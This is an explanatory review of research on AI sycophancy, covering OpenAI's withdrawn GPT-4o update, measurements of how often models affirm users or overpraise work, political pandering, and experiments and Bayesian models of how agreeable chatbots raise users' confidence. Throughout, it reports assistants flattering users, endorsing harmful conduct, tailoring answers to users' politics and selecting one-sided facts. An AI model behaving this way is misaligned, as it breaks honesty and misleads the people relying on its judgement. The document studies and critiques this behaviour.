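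The assistants were Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the result does not show how strongly current models react. The study's design is less dated. Sharma and colleagues compared verdicts on the same text in different conversations, so they did not need to decide what the right answer was. Most later studies had to decide this before they could call a reply sycophantic.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

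On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

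The programmer Simon Willison had found that first statement rather thin. Willison (2025) welcomed the longer one and likened it to the post-mortem that engineers write after an outage. The longer statement said that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

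The reward formula shows why that could matter so much. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering comment's score by 0.2 and the clicks raise it by 0.4. The total goes from −0.2 to +0.2. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, tuning on the main signal alone would cut the odds of flattery to about a seventh, while tuning on the sum would multiply them by about seven. (These numbers are invented too, as OpenAI has not published the real ones.) The timing of clicks also makes them less reliable for judging feedback on writing, because writers click when they read a comment, often weeks before an editor's or reader's response shows whether it was any good.

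OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not rerun the training to test it. It also explains only the sudden worsening. A later comparison of 11 models shows that a November 2024 version of GPT-4o already affirmed users far more often than people do.

### What the developers' rules ask for

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. System prompts are the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI also promised more safeguards for honesty, which it described as a principle of the Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave.

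The February 2025 version of the Model Spec covered this problem two months before the failed update. Under its rules, the assistant should not change its position just to agree with the user, and should give constructive criticism rather than a stream of praise when a user asks for a critique. OpenAI was using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks partly to teach its models to apply these principles, but this feedback worked against those principles.

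In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter and rules out even the white lies that many people consider polite, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. Claude may choose what to emphasise and phrase criticism kindly, so a writer can still expect to hear about the good opening before the weak ending, but calling the ending strong would break the rule against white lies.

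### Eleven models and the 49% figure

The most widely reported measurement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They studied social sycophancy, which is undue affirmation of a user's actions, outlook or self-image, rather than agreement with a stated fact. For example, an assistant that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" flatters the user while contradicting them.

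They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on 11,587 prompts from three datasets. The result means something different for each dataset.

The 3,027 requests for personal advice came with replies from newspaper columnists or popular Reddit commenters. Of the human replies that took a clear position on what the user had done or planned to do, 39% affirmed it. According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at about 58%, but an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists rates from 77% to 94%. Their average is 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. Cheng and colleagues do not explain how they get from 48 to 49.

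These percentages, including the 87%, leave out replies that were neutral or only implied approval, which made up 69% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of the models'. When all replies are counted, about 12% of people's replies explicitly affirmed the user, compared with 18% of Claude's and 39% of GPT-5's. The leading assistants affirmed users more often than people did on either count, but two of the smaller models, from Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family, fell slightly below the human rate when all replies were included.

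The second dataset contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

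That figure alone doesn't show that the models favour users, because they could give only one of two verdicts, and a model answering at random would have sided with the author 50% of the time. To distinguish bias from unreliability, we would also need to know how often the models condemned authors whom the community had cleared. The average rose to 56% when the models could reply at length, but the same problem applies.

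For the third dataset, the researchers collected 6,560 statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as lying about when one had posted documents. Models affirmed the behaviour in 47% of the replies that took a clear position, but this test had no human comparison. The rates ranged from 22% for the Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's. This wide range suggests that developers' choices matter, since all the models learned from broadly similar text.

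The advice dataset therefore provides the strongest evidence, and it also shows that sycophancy extended beyond the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 91%, as did GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after withdrawing the update and promising to do better.

### Praise for a jumble of balance

None of those prompts asked for comments on a piece of writing. A benchmark from June 2026 comes closer, because it measures praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, start from the observation that "Great job!" suits a child who has just done a sum and sounds absurd when said to an engineer. They score each reply as

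excess praise = praise given − praise warranted, or zero if the result is negative.

A language model measures the praise given by marking each sentence that praises the user and rating its intensity. The praise warranted depends on how good the user's contribution was and how good it would be expected to be from that person. The benchmark combines answers of known quality with users of various backgrounds, which gives 13,200 exchanges. Their subjects include school mathematics, chemistry, economics, moral reasoning, and grand-sounding sentences that mean nothing.

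| Model | Excessive praise, all replies | User only makes a statement | User adds "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

(The overall figure for GPT-5.4 does not fit the other two, which average about 11%. For the other models the figures agree.)

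Asking for an opinion, as writers do, made excessive praise more common in all four models. The subject mattered even more. Claude praised excessively in 0.3% of its replies about chemistry and 41.9% of those about moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9%. Feedback on an essay is surely closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry, since there is no answer key to check the praise against. Claude praised the "poetic, contemplative quality" of the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance".

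Models mostly praised the work rather than the person. They were most likely to overpraise insight, such as by calling an ordinary remark nuanced or original. A writer may find this harder to discount than "you're brilliant" because it sounds like an assessment of the text.

Praise also varied far less than the quality of the contributions. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the exchanges into ten groups by how much praise was warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, the warranted amount rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but the praise GPT-5.4 gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87, so the weakest contributions got too much praise and the best got too little. A writer will therefore have trouble telling from the assistant's enthusiasm that a draft is exceptional.

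The benchmark relies on two of its authors, who labelled 1,000 replies, to judge how much praise is too much. Two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, labelled replies without training in the method. They agreed moderately with each other and somewhat less with the authors. Claude's rate for moral reasoning was 29.6% in the authors' own labels but 41.9% in the benchmark, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

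### Agreeing with both sides

If an assistant's opinions follow the user's, two people with opposite politics should both find that it agrees with them. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested this in January and February 2026 on GPT-4o and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. A DeepSeek model played users with five political identities, from far left to far right, and three tones of voice. It argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating its ideology. Its instructions were to win the chatbot over, and to end the conversation with one code word if it succeeded and another if it gave up.

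Bisbee and colleagues report that the chatbots came to agree with the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, while the simulated users rarely changed their views. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives.

Many of the opposing positions are compatible, so agreeing with both sides is less damning than it sounds. For example, the far-right user held that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal held that medical professionals should determine whether vaccines are safe. A reasonable person could accept both. In addition, the DeepSeek model's own output determined when it had won.

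The factual questions at the end of each session are a stricter test because the right answer does not depend on who is asking. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave far-right users a flat "no" in roughly 60–70% of sessions, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. In the other sessions it usually hedged, for instance by acknowledging "concerns" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence. But it said "no" to practically everyone who asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, and it gave the same main cause of global warming regardless of the user's politics. In these answers, ChatGPT pandered by changing its emphasis where the question allowed it, without changing the best-established facts.

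Writers usually ask questions that an assistant could reasonably answer in more than one way. Whether a column's argument is persuasive, for example, is less settled than whether vaccines are safe. A political column also reveals its author's views at least as clearly as the simulated users revealed theirs. Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper limit because most people who discuss politics with a chatbot reveal far less about their views.

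They also scored the loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker", that users and ChatGPT chose in 7,674 political conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT. They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective. On a scale from −1 for wholly liberal wording to +1 for wholly conservative wording, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. Among conversations by the same person, the associated difference was 0.42 points.

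Preference training may not be the main reason assistants agree with writers. A language model first learns to continue text, and a term that has appeared twice in a text, such as "illegal immigrant", will usually appear again. An assistant commenting on a column could therefore describe the issue in the columnist's own terms even if no rater had ever rewarded it for agreeing.

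## How can agreement make a writer more certain without better evidence?

Suppose a columnist thinks there is an even chance that the argument in a draft is sound, and shows the draft to an honest but fallible reader. This reader praises 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, gives the value of the praise:

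odds after the praise = odds before × (chance of praise if sound ÷ chance of praise if unsound)

The fraction is 0.9/0.3, so praise triples the odds. Even odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If two more readers of the same kind independently praise the draft, the odds rise to 9 to 1 (90%) and then 27 to 1 (96%).

Suppose an assistant praises 90% of sound arguments and 90% of unsound ones. Because the rates are equal, its praise should leave the columnist 50% sure that an argument is sound, however often it comes. But a columnist who takes the assistant for an honest reader will repeat the earlier calculation and reach 96%. Three honest readers would all praise an unsound argument less than 3% of the time, whereas the assistant would praise it three times in a row about 73% of the time, even if its replies varied independently.

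Most assistants presumably fall somewhere between the two. Suppose an assistant praised 95% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones. If a writer were 50% confident that an argument was sound, three independent praises would justify raising that confidence only to 63%. A single criticism would justify lowering it to 20%, so it would be stronger evidence than the three praises combined.

### Asking again

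Repeated praise from one assistant is not independent evidence that a text is good. Within a conversation, the assistant's first verdict is part of the input for its second. Starting a new conversation removes that link but not the model's biases, so a model that overrates ornate prose will still do so.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far such habits carry over when small models make rough numerical estimates. In the main tests, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation was 0.59 for answers from two different models.

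Consulting several companies' assistants therefore helps, but less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

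effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel overall, but nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong together. By the same formula, three answers from one model whose errors correlate at 0.91 are equivalent to barely more than one independent answer. These tasks had agreed-upon correct answers, and the correlations may differ for opinions on essays.

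### Examples that fit the theory

Assistants also supply reasons and examples, and the choice of examples can mislead a writer even if each one is genuine. The underlying problem is older than chatbots, and Wason (1960) studied it in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them these followed a rule. The students wrote down more sets of three numbers, learned whether each set followed the rule, and announced what they thought the rule was once they felt highly confident.

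The rule was that the numbers increased. Six students got it right at their first announcement, and 22 announced something else, usually a narrower rule such as "increasing intervals of two". A student with that idea might try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits and feel encouraged, although it would fit either rule. The successful students tried eight sets on average, many of which broke the rule they had in mind, while the others tried fewer than four, mostly ones that obeyed it.

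People tend to test cases they expect to have the property they are looking for, a habit Klayman and Ha (1987) called a positive test strategy. It is often a sensible way to search, but it fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because then every test comes back positive.

An assistant can help a writer mistake examples that fit a belief for evidence that the belief is true. Suppose the writer believes that thrillers hold readers because of their short sentences, and asks for examples. The assistant can list a dozen real, gripping thrillers with short sentences, but it could give the same list even if sentence length had nothing to do with why they hold readers.

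### Why individuals move and the average does not

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how such examples affect someone who reasons correctly but misjudges where the examples come from. In their model, a user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). The user then picks one hypothesis, h*, with probability p(h* | d₀), and tells the chatbot which one it is.

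An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and supply fresh data from the world. With enough of it, the user would settle on the truth, provided the truth was among the hypotheses under consideration. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies data, d₁, of the kind one would expect if h* were true. The user takes d₁ for a fair sample of the world and applies Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

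The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′. To average the result over many users, we multiply it by how often the chatbot produces each d₁. Because users name each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it, that frequency is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), which equals the denominator, so the two cancel. Summing what remains over every d₁ gives p(h | d₀), so the average belief doesn't change.

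An invented case shows how this can happen while every individual changes their mind. A hundred novelists have each lost readers halfway through a book, and each thinks it 60% likely that the book is slow and 40% likely that it is confusing. If it is slow, 80% of readers' complaints will be about pace, compared with only 20% if it is confusing. Sixty novelists tell the assistant that the book is slow, and forty that it is confusing. The assistant then shows each novelist one complaint, chosen as if the theory they stated were true.

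| | Sees a complaint about pace | Sees a complaint about confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Said "slow" (60 novelists) | 48 | 12 |
| Said "confusing" (40 novelists) | 8 | 32 |
| Belief that the book is slow, afterwards | 86% | 27% |

The novelists' average belief that the book is slow is still 60%, but none of them is at 60% any more. Their average confidence in whichever theory they now favour has risen from 60% to 80%. If the exchanges continue, about sixty novelists will end up certain that the book is slow and about forty certain that it is confusing, whatever the real reason readers gave up.

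The average belief stays the same only if writers name each theory in proportion to how strongly they believe it. Writers probably tend to name the one they favour. If all hundred had said "slow", eighty would have seen a complaint about pace, and the average belief would have risen to 74%, though no evidence supported the increase.

### The number puzzle with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of Wason's puzzle in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. A chatbot running GPT-5.1, rather than the participants, chose the examples. Everyone saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They guessed and rated again after each of two more examples. The chatbot had different instructions for each of five groups, four of which appear in the table.

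| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default model, no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In the remaining group, the chatbot had instructions to validate people enthusiastically but none about examples, and 11.8% found the rule.

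People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model, yet the default model's users became slightly more confident. Even participants who never found the rule gained 10.5 points of confidence if they saw examples that fit their guesses, while those who saw contradicting examples lost 15.8.

The experiment does not establish that confirming examples hinder discovery more than disconfirming ones do. Discovery rates were 8.4% with confirming examples and 14.1% with disconfirming ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .143). A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in seven if the two kinds of example worked equally well.

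One possible reason is that the contradicting examples were not very informative. The set 2, 8, 14 refutes "goes up by two" but is consistent with "increasing even numbers", whereas a random set such as 40, 6, 18 refutes both. If so, the participants needed varied examples more than contradicting ones.

Batista and Griffiths also describe the default model and the fitting examples as statistically equivalent. For discovery, they allowed a difference of 11.9 percentage points in either direction. That is twice the default model's discovery rate, so equivalence on this measure tells us little. The two groups' similar gains in confidence are better evidence that the default model behaved like one told to confirm.

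Uneven dropout also makes the figure of −56.8 unreliable. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples. Perhaps the most baffled people gave up. But dropout can't explain the contrast between the groups. Even if every missing person had gained 100 points, the random group would still have lost about 32 on average. Dropout probably doesn't explain the gap in how many people found the rule either. If a quarter of the random group had left without an answer and would all have failed, 22% of the group would still have found it.

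The larger limitation is the task. People worked on a number puzzle that took most of them about five minutes, and they had nothing at stake. Novelists, by contrast, care about their theories and can look for evidence elsewhere. Batista and Griffiths add that in creative work, an assistant is often right to follow the user's idea.

### Can a perfect reasoner spiral?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations to see whether a flawless reasoner could become certain of something false, and whether a warning about sycophancy would help. The conversations concern a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round:

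1. The user states an opinion, picking each answer with a chance equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the true answer.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it chooses whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and otherwise it reports one of the two at random.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule.

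The user starts with 50% confidence in the false answer and talks for 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if that confidence ever reaches 99%. Each fact shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user who takes the facts at face value reaches 99% once the facts for the false answer outnumber the facts against it by twelve.

Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they happened to half the users of one that always flattered and could invent facts. Its replies contained no information about the world, so users became certain of whichever answer they had first leaned toward. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

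Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. Each fact has a 40% chance of favouring the false answer, so when the chatbot has two facts to choose from, at least one favours the false answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who leans towards the false answer therefore gets support from true facts in most replies. An assistant could likewise strengthen a columnist's one-sided case for closing the city centre to cars using only true statements.

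Chandra and colleagues then gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot worked, except for the value of π, which the user had to estimate during the conversation. Spirals became much rarer. With a chatbot that invented facts, the rate of spirals fell once π reached 0.6, because such constant agreement was easy to detect. With a chatbot that only selected facts, the rate kept rising with π. Informed users were more vulnerable to this chatbot than to the one that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

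Chandra and colleagues ran a simulation, though United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* presents it as a proof that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed". Even in the simulation's worst case, half the users reach no false certainty. The researchers chose numbers they considered plausible, and they report that a different starting belief or threshold changes how often spirals occur but not the pattern.

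The simulation also assumes that the user learns about the question only from the chatbot. A writer who shows a draft to an editor halfway through gets evidence that the simulated user doesn't. The simulated question has one fixed answer and every fact carries equal weight, which is rarely true of a question about a draft.

Real conversations offer some support for the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs that contained delusional beliefs, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. But these conversations were unusual, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary ones.

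### What the writer believes about the assistant

In all this work, the most important assumption is the user's belief about how the assistant chooses its replies. The columnist's only error was to assume that the assistant had a 30% chance of praising an unsound argument, when the real chance was 90%. Batista and Griffiths's user mistook selected examples for a fair sample. In the simulations, spirals became much rarer when the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, although the chatbot had not changed.

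In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) found that people do read the same evidence differently depending on this belief. They used a game with five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wins if a judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. A six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer" is weak support at face value. But a contestant who wanted to win would show the longest stick available, so the other four are probably shorter.

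The 723 participants first predicted which stick a contestant would show, then acted as the judge. Two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, they judged against the contestant, averaging 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The rest stayed at 50. By the same logic, a writer who believes that an assistant always picks out the best feature of a draft should take praise for clear headings as a bad sign about the draft.

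Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, describe a model in which this kind of discounting works well. The assistant in the model has its own imperfect estimate of the right answer and shifts its message towards the user's side. Users subtract the shift they expect, then combine what is left with their own view.

For example, two columnists might rate the car ban at 7 and 3 out of 10. The assistant's estimate is 5, but it flatters each columnist by moving one point toward their view, so it tells the supporter 6 and the opponent 4. If both expect one point of flattery, they correct the message to 5, average it with their own rating, and end at 6 and 4. If they expect no flattery, they average the uncorrected message with their own rating and end at 6.5 and 3.5, still closer together than they began. They would move apart only if the flattery exceeded what they expected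 by more than two points, half the initial distance between them.

These columnists reason as well as Chandra and colleagues' informed users, but their problem is easier because every message they receive contains the assistant's real estimate, and they know roughly how much sycophancy to subtract. The informed users have to work out both the answer and how sycophantic the assistant is from the same replies, some of which contain only information that supports the opinion they have just given.

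A writer who has heard an assistant's comments only on drafts of unknown quality is in much the same position as those informed users. Submitting a few pieces known to be bad would give the writer a separate estimate of how much to discount the assistant's praise. Many people may already discount it somewhat, since Conlon and Schwardmann found in an experiment with 1,500 participants that choices were consistent with users correcting for sycophancy on average.

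## Do agreeable assistants strengthen the views people already hold?

Assistants can make people more extreme and more certain when researchers instruct them to agree. Without that instruction, they usually have not, and in one large experiment an ordinary assistant brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together.

The results look more contradictory than they are because "sycophancy" has several meanings in this research. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have used the word for agreeing with factual errors, endorsing someone's conduct in a quarrel, supporting political opinions and failing to question how a user frames a problem. They have also compared sycophantic assistants with very different alternatives.

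### One-sided questions

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early experiment on what people ask a chatbot. The 115 participants researched a controversial topic, such as whether to forgive student debt, and then wrote an essay of 50 to 100 words. Some used a conventional search engine, which listed articles. Others questioned a chatbot, which summarised what it found, with or without links to the sources.

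All the systems searched a balanced collection of 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. Even so, people asked more one-sided questions when they used a chatbot. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot biased towards the user's existing view made the questions even more one-sided.

A conversation with an assistant can narrow a writer's research even if the assistant doesn't flatter them. A columnist who asks how car-free centres help shops will get an answer about the benefits, even from an impartial assistant. This isn't yet entrenchment, because a writer making a case has good reason to look for arguments that support it.

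### Political conversations

The best evidence of entrenchment comes from three experiments with 3,285 people in total, which Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot had no special instructions for one group, was told to validate the participant's perspective for a second, and was told to question it for a third. A fourth group talked to it about owning dogs and cats.

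The second experiment had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

People who talked to a validating chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, while people who talked to a disagreeable one became less so. Conlon and Schwardmann, discussing this work, note that the default chatbots had no effect on attitudes. The "sycophantic AI" in the study's title is therefore a chatbot that researchers had told to validate people.

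The third experiment, with 1,183 participants and models from three companies, separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, which usually occur together. Some of the validating chatbots offered facts that supported the participant's view, and others offered only validation. The disagreeable chatbots also varied in whether they offered facts. One-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and more certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation.

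A writer who watches only for compliments may overlook selective evidence. For example, an assistant might give a columnist a list of four cities where trade grew after the centre closed to cars, but leave out the cities where it shrank. That reply may harden the columnist's opinion more than "This is a superb column", which is easy to be suspicious of.

Participants didn't seem to notice the slant, either. They considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

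A later experiment found no such movement in people's opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and write at least 100 characters about their position on it. GPT-4.1 then played someone from their own party or the other party and either agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with a summary of their own statement. Whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed made no detectable difference to how extreme their positions were.

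The rating scale may explain part of this. Participants had just checked and corrected the summary, so most of them presumably already agreed with it strongly, and an agreeable chatbot could hardly raise their ratings. But a disagreeable chatbot had plenty of room to lower them and didn't. Perhaps people hold a position more firmly once they have written it out. If so, because columnists have written much more than 100 characters, they may be harder to sway in either direction than the people in the gun control experiment.

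### A real quarrel

Cheng and colleagues measured how often assistants affirm their users and also tested how affirmation affects people. In their third study, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot in a live, eight-turn chat. Some talked to a version that affirmed users about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the others talked to a version that was not sycophantic.

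People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26), an increase of about 25%. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75), a reduction of about 10%. These are substantial differences after one conversation, especially about events the participants had lived through.

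However, the study compared two chatbots with each other. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the second version as "anti-sycophantic" and point out that the study does not show how either group compares with people who had no AI to talk to. The result would have been the same if the affirming chatbot had changed nothing and the disapproving one had lowered people's sense of being right by 1.03 points.

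Agreeable assistants could realistically strengthen the views people already hold, because chatbots that argue back do change people's views. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 people in which chatbots opposed each participant's most polarised political opinion, and the participants' opinions became less extreme. Cheng and colleagues have good evidence that an agreeable assistant leaves people surer of themselves than a critical one does, but a writer deciding whether to consult an assistant at all needs a comparison with using none.

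It is also hard to say which group in the quarrel study ended up with better judgement, because each chatbot received only one person's account, and some of those people may well have been right.

### More confidence, same decision

*Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest of these experiments, but gives the most detail about how agreement affects someone's thinking. The 31 participants considered three moral dilemmas, including whether to tell a friend, shortly before the wedding, that the friend's fiancé had been unfaithful. They chose what to do, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, discussed the dilemma with GPT-4o in Korean, and then chose and rated again.

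Each participant had three conversations with the chatbot. In one, it praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative. In another, it withheld judgement and called any choice valid. In the third, it presented the advantages and disadvantages of both options.

Confidence rose by 9.0 points after praise, 8.4 after withheld judgement and 4.7 after the balanced conversation. Participants changed their decision in only 3 of the 93 sessions (3.2%), so measuring decisions alone would have shown almost no effect.

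The balanced conversations also left people more open-minded. On questions about dogmatism, where 7 is the most open score, people averaged 5.18 after a balanced conversation, 4.09 after praise and 4.29 after withheld judgement. One participant said that after a few exchanges with the praising chatbot, "I felt there was no need to talk anymore".

Surprisingly, withholding judgement raised participants' confidence almost as much as praise did. Most participants found it insincere, but some took it as tacit approval. A columnist who asks whether an argument holds up and hears that it depends on what the column is for might likewise assume that there are no objections to the argument.

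The study had no group that thought about the dilemmas alone, so we can't tell how much of the rise in confidence came from having a few more minutes to think. Some of the rise may also have been justified. After the balanced conversations, participants described their positions as more sophisticated, and someone who has dealt with an objection has a reason to feel more confident.

### Thirty decisions, with and without an assistant

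Conlon and Schwardmann's March 2026 experiment included people who decided without AI. About 1,500 American adults each completed ten tasks from a set of 30 that economists use to study decisions. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on the participant's preferences, such as deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

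Participants read a task and said which of two ways they were leaning. For some tasks, they then decided immediately. For others, they first spent about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the opening message usually stated their leaning. The chatbot's instructions were to act either like an ordinary consumer assistant or like one that also helps people feel confident in the way they are leaning.

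Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions, for example towards giving the stranger a lot and towards giving little. To combine tasks, they expressed every decision in standard deviations, a measure of how much decisions in a task usually vary. The effect of a chat on the gap is then

change in gap = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

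A positive result means the chat pushed the groups apart. The ordinary assistant lowered the decisions of people leaning up by 0.113 and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103, so the gap changed by about −0.22.

| | Share of the assistant's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary assistant | 62% | 0.81 |
| Assistant told to build confidence | 77% | 1.00 |

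The ordinary assistant reduced the gap by about a fifth, although it mostly gave people arguments for their own side. The more sycophantic version left the gap almost the same as with no chat. Its estimated effect was −0.03 (95% confidence interval about −0.10 to +0.04), so it is very unlikely to have pushed people much further apart.

The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. Ten of these results were statistically significant at a fairly loose threshold (p < .10). The gap widened significantly, at the same threshold, in one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one or two such results would be expected by chance.

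Entrenchment can also mean becoming more certain without becoming more extreme. The ordinary assistant made people more confident that they had made the best decision. In tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy also improved, by 0.12 standard deviations, which justifies at least some of the extra confidence. In the other tasks, nobody can check whether it was justified. But the two groups, which started out leaning in opposite directions, did not become more certain of those directions (a change of −0.05, p = .18). On the whole, people became surer of a decision that was less extreme than the one they would have made alone.

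### What experts predicted

Few researchers predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. When asked to assume that the assistant was sycophantic, 82.3% predicted that it would move people's views further apart. Only 10.0% predicted a convergence as large as the actual one, which was 0.13 standard deviations on the survey's slightly different measure.

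The survey brought up sycophancy just before asking for predictions, which may have encouraged pessimistic answers. Almost three-quarters of the experts who predicted convergence expected it to grow with sycophancy, presumably because people would see through the flattery and reconsider, but the experiment found the opposite.

### Was the assistant unusually restrained?

Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether the assistant in the experiment was less sycophantic than those people normally use. They sent the opening messages for all 30 tasks, with each possible leaning, to 102 other models from 17 companies. The models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but 73.5% were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version told to build confidence. Models had not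 become more sycophantic since 2024.

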